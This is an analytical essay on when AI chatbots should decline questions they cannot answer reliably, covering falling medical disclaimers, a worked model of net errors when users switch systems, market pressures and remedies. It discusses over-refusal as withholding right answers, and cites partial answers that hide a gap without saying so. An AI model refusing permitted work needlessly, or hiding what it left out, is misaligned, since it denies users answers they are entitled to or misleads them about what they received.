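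Chatbots have largely stopped including disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

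The baseline is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so some newer answers may still have included that advice. The older disclaimers were also poorly placed, since that model added them to 81% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a factual error can be very dangerous. Patients can learn little about whether an answer is right from a standard sentence that appears on some subjects and not others.

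Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the disclaimers disappeared. For medical images, more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, so developers may have thought them less necessary. Developers may also have removed disclaimers because users found them annoying. Whatever the reason, patients now have fewer reminders that an answer could be wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a system declines 100 questions, of which it would have answered 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Half of the users give up, and the other half turn to a less accurate system that gets 40% of such questions right.

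The 50 users who give up would have received 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and now they receive none. The 50 who switch would have received the same mix, but the second system gives them 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Declining therefore prevents 20 errors and adds 10, which leaves users with 10 fewer wrong answers and 40 fewer right ones overall.

The table shows how this changes with the share of users who switch.

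| Users who switch | Right answers received | Wrong answers received | Right answers lost | Net errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 25% | 10 | 15 | 50 | 25 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 75% | 30 | 45 | 30 | −5 |

If nobody switches, declining is worthwhile when an error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If half switch, an error has to do more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. If more than two thirds switch, declining increases the number of errors, so it isn't worthwhile however harmful an error is.

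More generally, let $p$ be the share that the first system would have got right, $q$ the share that the second gets right, and $s$ the share of users who switch. As long as declining reduces errors at all, it is better than answering only if the penalty for an error exceeds

$$L=\frac{p-sq}{(1-p)-s(1-q)}.$$

The usual threshold rule is the case $s=0$. With $p=0.6$, $q=0.4$ and $s=0.5$, the formula gives 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.8 for that system. If nobody switched, the threshold would be 0.6.

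The example above favours answering because the system declines far too often. Suppose instead that it would have got only 20 of the 100 questions right, and that the second system does no better. If half of the users switch, declining avoids 40 errors and loses only 10 right answers. Declining also does better if users go to a more reliable source. In the original example, where the system would have got 60 questions right, suppose half of the users went to a specialist who is right 90% of the time. They would get 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so declining would avoid 35 errors and lose 15 right answers. A refusal that directs people to a good source is therefore much better than one that leaves them to find their own.

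Nobody has measured $s$ for questions whose answers can't be checked. Kireyev's drops of 3 to 17 points are far below half, but they reflect only extra departures from a conversation, and many people may use a second chatbot without leaving the first. The example also assumes that users believe whatever the second system tells them, which some don't. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted a chatbot's invented answer in more than half of cases but did not accept it in many others.

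### The pressure on a cautious developer

Developers can see the drawbacks of declining more easily than the benefits. Users notice immediately when a model declines, and may complain or leave, but they can't tell when a refusal has prevented an error because the wrong answer never appeared. Users eventually discover some errors on questions they can check, which gives a cautious system a chance to earn a good reputation. If the answers can't be checked, a rival that guesses confidently can keep its reputation indefinitely.

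A user who leaves because the system declined some questions also stops asking the ones it would have answered well. Suppose a subscriber asks 100 questions a month and the system declines five. If those five refusals make the subscriber cancel, the developer also loses the income from the other 95. So a developer who believed that declining was better for the user in all five cases might still rationally make the model answer.

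Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena) to estimate how people choose between models when some may refuse. Closed models gave better responses than open ones but refused more often, which let lower-quality open models compete for risky requests. As in the worked example, refusals by the better system sent some demand to a worse one.

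Their estimates are for requests that models refuse on safety grounds, and there may be less demand for guesses than for forbidden content, but the same logic applies. If only one developer raises its confidence threshold, some of its users will take their questions to a less careful rival, and the public will get only part of the benefit.

### Ways to reduce the pressure

Common standards would address this most directly, because switching would achieve nothing if every developer declined the same doubtful questions. The example would then move from the 50% row of the table to the first row, where declining avoids 40 errors instead of 10. Users could still turn to models outside the standard, including open ones that anyone can run and modify. Kireyev and Vitorino also estimate that uniform rules on refusals could increase market concentration in favour of closed models, because open models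 would lose one of their attractions. A standard that demanded too much caution would leave people with nowhere to get the right answers that every system withheld.

A published ranking can work as a mild, voluntary standard. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis's list on net score even though it is about nine points less accurate than Claude Fable 5.1. Customers who choose by net score reward developers for caution. But the questions in that test all have known answers, so a developer could do well on it and still let its model guess freely about strategy.

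Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm that wrong answers cause, which should make declining more attractive. But a claimant has to show that the answer was wrong, which is hardest when the answer is difficult to check. People are also unlikely to sue over a right answer that a model withheld. Liability might therefore make a developer too cautious about drug doses, where errors are easy to prove, without making it more cautious about business plans.

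Developers could also let users choose how cautious the system should be. Someone who wants a guess could get one without going elsewhere, and a doctor could ask for a stricter threshold. Since a threshold stated in the prompt has little effect on small models, a caution setting should control a filter outside the model. When Moon applied a threshold of 0.5 to confidence scores corrected with an answer key, the models answered 46% of the questions on average and got 71% of those right.

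If users can choose how cautious a system is, some may choose badly. Experienced Claude Code users often let the agent proceed without asking, and many chatbot users would presumably set caution as low as possible. That is reasonable for brainstorming but worrying when someone is deciding whether to stop a medicine. A developer could set a minimum level of caution for questions where an error would do serious harm, although some users who want less caution would then leave.

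Partial answers may be the most practical option, because they give people a reason to stay. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. If they cut switching from 50% to 25% in the worked example, the net number of errors avoided would rise from 10 to 25, provided the partial answers contained no errors.

But Zheng and colleagues' partial answers were deliberately vague, with no statement that anything was missing. That may be acceptable for a request the model classifies as dangerous. For a question it can't answer reliably, hiding the gap would be misleading, and a user who can't check the answer might not notice. HALT's "Unsure from Here" is a better approach. Asked whether a company should expand into Poland, a system could give the tax rates and market size with sources, then say that it can't reliably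 judge whether customers will switch brands, and suggest a small trial.

Current approval training is unlikely to produce partial answers. Zheng and colleagues found that nine leading models rarely gave partial answers to risky requests, and that six reward models scored such answers lower than users' reactions would justify.
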